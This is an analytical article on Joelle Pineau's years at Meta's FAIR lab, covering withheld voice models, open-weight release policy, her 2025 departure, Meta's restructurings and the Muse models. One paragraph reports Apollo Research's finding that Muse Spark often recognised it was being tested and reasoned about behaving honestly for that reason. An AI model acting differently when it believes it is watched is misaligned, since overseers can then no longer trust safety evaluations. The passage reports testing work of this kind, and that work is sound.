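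The licence relies on users to follow its terms. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told NPR that an "army of experts" could follow how people used the model, but Meta cannot see what someone does with a copy on a private computer. David Evan Harris, a former research manager for responsible AI at Meta, told Nover that the only enforcement is the threat of a lawsuit. That threat may restrain a large company with assets to lose but does little to deter an anonymous fraudster.

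### Voicebox and Audiobox

A month before it released Llama 2, Meta withheld Voicebox, a speech model that could imitate a voice from a two-second sample. The company shared examples of the output and a research paper, but not the model or code, because of "the potential risks of misuse" (*Introducing Voicebox*, 2023).

Pineau has described a similar decision without naming the model. She told University Affairs that her team had withheld a text-to-speech model that could reproduce a voice from a single sample, because no mechanism like watermarking existed at the time to authenticate synthetic voices. The model was probably Voicebox, as inferred from her description and her statement to Computer Weekly that FAIR had published research on a voice model without releasing it. She also had some connection with this line of work, since *Audiobox* (2023), the paper on Voicebox's successor, thanks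 her for "organizational support."

Pineau's explanation fits badly with the fact that, by June 2023, Meta had already built what it called a "highly effective classifier" that could tell Voicebox's output from real speech. She may have considered it too weak. A classifier detects traces that a model happens to leave in its output, whereas a watermark is a signal that the developer adds on purpose. Someone with the weights could retrain the model to leave different traces.

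Five months later, Meta's *Audiobox* (2023) described a new model that watermarked its audio with a signal that people could not hear but a detector could find, even in short stretches. Meta said the watermark had withstood a broad range of attacks. The company still offered the weights only to hand-selected people and institutions with experience in speech research, under a research-only licence, which suggests that the lack of a watermark had not been the only obstacle to a full release.

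Meta released a public demo. To add a voice, users had to read a frequently changing prompt aloud, which made it hard to use a recording of someone else. VentureBeat reported that Meta barred commercial use and closed the demo to residents of Illinois and Texas because of those states' laws on collecting audio. VentureBeat's reporter found the clone of his own voice "eerily similar". By February 2026, Meta had taken the demo offline.

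Meta had good reason to withhold the weights even with a watermark. It can ensure that every clip generated on its own servers carries the watermark, but someone who has the model can try to remove the step that adds it. *Watermarking for AI Content Detection* (2025), a review of the field, describes synthetic speech as increasingly difficult to distinguish from real speech and still lists resistance to attack among the challenges for audio watermarks.

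Withholding Voicebox did little to limit voice cloning, because start-ups such as ElevenLabs were developing it too. It also prevented outsiders from testing Meta's classifier on the model itself. FAIR later regained some of that outside scrutiny by letting a small group of academics examine its AudioSeal watermarking technique, as Pineau told Computer Weekly.

The decision to withhold Voicebox follows Pineau's rule that a model should be released less widely when nobody can reliably reduce the harm. It is harder to see how the release of LLaMA four months earlier followed the same rule. A language model can also help a fraudster impersonate a relative, and Meta had no reliable way to identify text written by LLaMA. FAIR may have thought that a cloned voice was more convincing than a written message, or that LLaMA was much more valuable to researchers, but Meta did not publish a comparison.

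### Measurable harms and existential risk

Pineau's approach to release reflects her view of which risks deserve attention. She told MIT Sloan Management Review that she spends little time on existential threats, because the scenarios are too hypothetical to support good science or good policy. She prefers to work on present harms that researchers can measure, such as face detection that works worse for under-represented groups. In 2025, she told University Affairs that predictions of AI dominating humanity assume continued exponential growth, which is rare in the physical world and may run into energy limits.

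Pineau does consider some catastrophic dangers. Her team learned to evaluate its open models for risks that included the invention of chemical or biological weapons. She apparently judges a risk by whether researchers can measure it rather than by how severe it would be.

This is a sensible way to choose research projects but a less safe basis for publishing weights. A company that discovers a new danger in a closed model can change the model or withdraw it. With open weights, it has to find the danger before release, and it can test only for dangers someone has thought of. Users can also remove an open model's built-in safeguards, a risk the Biden administration singled out in its October 2023 executive order on AI. Pineau's point about exponential growth does not remove the problem, because a model could become able to cause serious harm before growth stops.

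Harris told Nover that an open language model is a "dream tool" for people who want to deceive voters and spread distrust in elections. He also said that openness gets many people to do "free labor for Meta" by making its models better and more efficient. Pineau counts the same contributions as a benefit, and the volunteers do get a free model in return. The election risk is the stronger objection, because voters bear it without having agreed to it. Harris gave Nover no example of a campaign that had used Llama this way, but election deception is the kind of present harm that Pineau says should come first.

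Others worry more about future models. When Zuckerberg said in early 2024 that he wanted to build human-level AI and make it open source, Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, called the idea "really very scary". Meta's leaders did not argue for releasing every model. Clegg had told NPR that extremely powerful systems should stay "under lock and key", and that governments should decide whether companies may release them. Pineau likewise said that society as a whole has to discuss the most capable models.

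In April 2026 Meta was planning to release open versions of its next models, but first wanted to make sure they would not add new levels of safety risk, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Manning had similarly judged LLaMA by comparing it with what was already available. This test's weakness is that every open release raises the level of risk against which a company measures the next one.

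## The 2025 departure and what followed at Meta

On 1 April 2025, Pineau announced that she would leave Meta after eight years. Her last day was 30 May, and Meta did not immediately name a successor. The timing was awkward for Meta, which planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI infrastructure that year and released Llama 4, its newest family of language models, four days after her announcement.

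### The reasons Pineau gave

In the post announcing her departure, which Fortune quoted, Pineau wrote that the AI race was accelerating and Meta was preparing for its next chapter, so it was "time to create space for others to pursue the work". About a week later she gave Goldman a more personal reason, saying the time was right to refocus her energy before a new adventure. She said she was still very enthusiastic about Meta's AI strategy, and that the company strongly supported exploratory research and FAIR's existence as a distinct organisation.

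After she left, Pineau told University Affairs that she had taken her work as far as she could. As the political climate in the United States shifted, she wanted to contribute to Canada's "digital sovereignty", by which she mainly meant not depending entirely on other countries for computing infrastructure and data. She said Canadian academics have to share a limited number of federal supercomputers or pay for cloud services hosted abroad.

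These reasons are compatible, but only the later ones suggest that she had reached a limit at Meta. In April she was still an employee and was helping look for her successor, so she had good reason to be diplomatic. She also told University Affairs that she had worked for Facebook because it was "at the time" the only company openly doing cutting-edge research on large models. She may have been hinting that Meta had changed, but she has not publicly blamed her departure on a retreat from openness.

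### What others thought it meant

Goldman spoke to seven former Meta employees in the week after the announcement, some of them anonymously. One said FAIR had been "dying a slow death", and other former members of the lab felt much the same. They complained about the shift towards products and said FAIR got less computing power than the generative AI teams. Meta would neither confirm nor deny the claim about computing power.

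Seven people are a small sample of a lab with about 1,000 employees, and people who have left may be unhappier than those who stayed. Goldman says when some of them worked at Meta, and most of those had left by 2023, before the company put FAIR and GenAI in a single group. They knew from experience how FAIR used to work, but probably knew its condition in 2025 only from former colleagues. Goldman's count of at least eight top researchers leaving in the previous year is firmer evidence.

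LeCun, who was running FAIR until Meta found a new head, told Goldman that it was "more like a new beginning". In his view, a separate product group freed FAIR to work on what he calls advanced machine intelligence, meaning machines that understand the world, reason and plan as efficiently as people and animals do. He doubts language models will ever reach that level. Meta said its strategy would not change and it remained committed to FAIR, though it added that the lab's long-term research would "ultimately allow us to build our best products".

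Some former staff thought a focus on products was natural. William Falcon, who did part of his doctoral research at FAIR in 2019, said researchers there had worked like professors, but with high pay and far more computing power. He called this a "honeymoon period". Erik Meijer, a former engineer and researcher at Meta, which laid off his team in 2022, thought companies should pay universities to do fundamental research and keep their own labs close to products. He said it would be "great if FAIR disappears".

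Falcon and Meijer judged whether the change was bad, and neither denied that it was happening. LeCun and Meta predicted that FAIR would keep its long-term mission and the support to pursue it, a prediction that can be checked against later events.

### The Llama 4 dispute

Llama 4 was a poor start for Meta's strategy, though FAIR had not led the work. Ahmad Al-Dahle's GenAI group released the model on a Saturday, and Goldman reports that researchers criticised the seemingly rushed launch, the lack of transparency and the possibly inflated test results.

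Much of the argument about the results concerned LMArena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. Meta's launch post gave a high LMArena score for an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation. The version that people could download ranked far lower when LMArena tested it. Meta denied having trained its models on test questions. A year later, VentureBeat wrote that the launch had ended in "admissions of gaming benchmarks", but did not specify who had made them.

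The episode supports Pineau's argument that openness lets outsiders check a company's claims, but it counts against her argument that the prospect of scrutiny makes the company more careful. Because the weights were public, outsiders could run the released model and see that the advertised score did not apply to it. Meta knew they would be able to do this and still led with the flattering number.

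### FAIR after Pineau

Meta began reorganising its AI teams again before Pineau's last day. In May 2025 Chris Cox, the chief product officer, divided the work between a products team and a unit called AGI Foundations, which took charge of Llama. According to Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google*, FAIR stayed separate but lost a multimedia team to AGI Foundations.

The same month, Meta chose Rob Fergus to run FAIR. He had worked at Meta before spending about five years as a research director at Google DeepMind, according to AIChief's *Meta Recruits Former DeepMind Director Robert Fergus to Head FAIR* (2025). Notebookcheck describes him as a co-founder of FAIR, a background that fitted Meta's promise of continuity.

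FAIR stayed separate for about another month. On 30 June Zuckerberg created Meta Superintelligence Labs and put FAIR inside it, along with the product teams and the teams building Meta's main models. He made Alexandr Wang, former head of the data-labelling company Scale AI, Meta's first chief AI officer, according to a memo obtained by Fortune (2025). In July Zuckerberg named Shengjia Zhao, who had worked on ChatGPT at OpenAI, as the new organisation's chief scientist. LeCun remained chief scientist of FAIR alone and would report to Wang, a person familiar with the matter told Fortune (2025).

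In August Meta divided Superintelligence Labs into four groups. It was the company's fourth restructuring of its AI work in six months, according to Huang, in *Meta Plans Fourth Restructuring of AI Efforts in Six Months*. Built In's *Inside Meta Superintelligence Labs* lists them:

- TBD Lab, under Wang, develops the large language models.
- FAIR, under Fergus, does long-term research.
- Products and Applied Research, under Nat Friedman, the former head of GitHub, puts the models and research into consumer products.
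- MSL Infra, under Aparna Ramani, runs the infrastructure.

The Decoder's *LeCun now reports to Alexandr Wang* explains that FAIR was to remain the main research hub, developing ideas that Meta could later use to train larger models. This role is narrower than FAIR's founding mission.

That autumn, FAIR had to start putting its work through an additional review before publishing it, two people familiar with the matter told The Information. Of the changes at Meta, this one most directly affected Pineau's idea of responsible research. Six people said some FAIR members saw the review as a new limit on their freedom to share research. The Information also reported that Meta was pushing FAIR to contribute more to products and spend less time sharing research that could help competitors.

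Extra review can make research more responsible if it catches a privacy problem or a dangerous capability, and Pineau herself had withheld a model she thought too risky. But if the purpose is to protect a commercial lead, the review can also hold back results that outsiders need to check the company's claims. Meta has not published the criteria, and there is no public count of papers the reviewers delayed or stopped.

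Two of The Information's sources said LeCun was so unhappy that he talked to colleagues in September about resigning as FAIR's chief scientist. The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules* adds that Zhao's appointment was part of the reason.

In October Meta cut about 600 jobs in Superintelligence Labs, leaving just under 3,000. R&D World reported that the cuts affected FAIR, among other groups, but FAIR's share of them is not public. People familiar with the matter had told CNBC that FAIR and the product teams were competing for computing resources, which supports the complaint that former employees made to Goldman in April.

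LeCun left in November 2025, less than six months after Pineau. He then co-founded a company in Paris called Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, named after the goal that was supposed to give FAIR a new beginning. His prediction of that new beginning failed, since he took the project elsewhere. Meta's plans changed less than three months after the company said they would not.

The "slow death" reading was more accurate, but overstated. In June 2026, more than a year after Pineau's departure, Fergus was still running FAIR and senior researchers were still joining it. One was Sanmi Koyejo, a co-founder of the AI security company Virtue AI, according to Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026).

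Another Virtue AI co-founder, Dawn Song, became Meta's vice-president of AI research, the title Pineau had held. Song reports to Friedman rather than to Fergus, and the holder of that title no longer leads FAIR. She wants agents that are "economically valuable" and considers many benchmarks irrelevant, according to *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents* (Hale, 2026). Pineau, by contrast, had wanted FAIR to look years ahead. FAIR remains one of the four groups in Superintelligence Labs and has its own head, but it no longer has the separate standing or the freedom to publish that it had under Pineau.

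### Muse Spark, first closed and then open

Notebookcheck reported in August 2025 that Meta's leaders had already debated a closed flagship model that summer and had abandoned Behemoth, an unreleased model, after disappointing tests. Wang's team started from scratch.

The result was Muse Spark, which Meta launched on 8 April 2026 without releasing the weights. It was available to the public through the Meta AI app and website, and to selected developers through a private API. It scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, while Llama 4 Maverick had scored 18. The Next Web's *Meta’s Muse Spark is here* (2026) suggests that Meta withheld the weights because it had caught up with most of its rivals and now had more to lose by giving its work away. The article gives less weight to Meta's suggestion that the closure was temporary.

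Muse Spark still received some outside scrutiny after Meta closed the model. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, found that Muse Spark often recognised when it was being tested and reasoned that it should behave honestly because of this. Meta decided that the finding should not block the release. The finding matters because a model that behaves well only during tests can make every safety result look better than it should. It also shows that a company can get useful criticism of a closed model by inviting a tester in, although the company then chooses who tests the model and for how long, whereas anyone could test Llama 4.

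Wang said at the launch that Meta had "plans to open-source future versions". Two days earlier, Axios had reported that Meta would keep some of its largest models proprietary. Meta has since released two open models in the Muse family.

The smaller one, Muse Glimmer, came out on 10 August 2026, sixteen months after Llama 4. It has 30 billion parameters and can run on a personal computer with one consumer graphics card. Meta trained it partly on data generated by its closed Muse Spark models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026). Meta released it under the Apache License, a standard open-source licence with none of Llama 2's disputed restrictions.

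On 15 October Meta kept Wang's promise more fully by releasing the weights of Muse Spark Open, a version of Muse Spark 1.2 (PyTorch, *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights*, 2026). The model has 816 billion parameters, of which it uses 42 billion at a time. It can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). The licence has "limited commercial terms" that let many developers, though not all, use the model for free. The title of Chen (2026) sums up the release well: *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*. Meta now calls the model "open-weight", which avoids repeating its dispute with the Open Source Initiative over Llama 2.

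Meta also explained the safety decision more clearly than it had for the first LLaMA. It gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training because the weights would be public, and tested it against a written framework that sets thresholds for the most severe risks. Meta said the model met them. But it published the weights with only a model card and promised the full evaluation report later.

### What the departure caused

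Much of the decline that people associate with Pineau's resignation came before it. FAIR had already lost Llama, many of its researchers and much of its priority within Meta. These losses may have contributed to her decision to leave.

The later changes have more likely causes than Pineau's absence. VentureBeat attributes the overhaul of summer 2025 to the poor reception of Llama 4, which neither Pineau nor FAIR was in charge of. Wang then brought in his own team and priorities. Other companies were also becoming more closed. Axios notes that Alibaba, long a major publisher of open models, had kept its most powerful new Qwen models proprietary.

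Her absence may still have made a difference. She said she had defended open research within the executive team, which implies that some colleagues needed persuading. Within about three months of her last day, the company's leaders were debating a closed flagship model, and the new publication review followed soon after. She might have softened or delayed these decisions, but nobody has said publicly that she would have prevented them. Meta also returned to publishing weights in 2026 without her.

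### Pineau at Cohere

By August 2025 Pineau had joined Cohere, an AI company based in Toronto, as chief AI officer. The move fits the reason she had given University Affairs. Cohere sells language models and AI agents to businesses and governments, which can run them on their own servers. It markets this as "sovereign AI", because the customer's data does not have to pass through a foreign cloud company.

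Cohere also presents itself as a supporter of open science. In a 4 December 2026 post, it contrasts itself with labs that "seem to lock away their tech" and describes grants for outside projects, such as a Toronto nonprofit's tool for helping frontline workers find housing and food services. Cohere employee Madeline Smith makes much the same argument in the post as Pineau did at Meta, saying that the company releases its models openly so that researchers can study, adapt and evaluate them, which allows "independent scrutiny of AI systems".

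Cohere's terms are narrower than "openly" suggests. It released the weights of Command A, its main language model of March 2025, under a licence that forbids commercial use, so researchers could study the model but a company that wanted to build a product on it had to pay. The release came before Pineau arrived, and its terms reflect a difference between Cohere's business and Meta's. Cohere sells its models, while Meta earns its money from advertising and could give Llama away with little effect on its sales.
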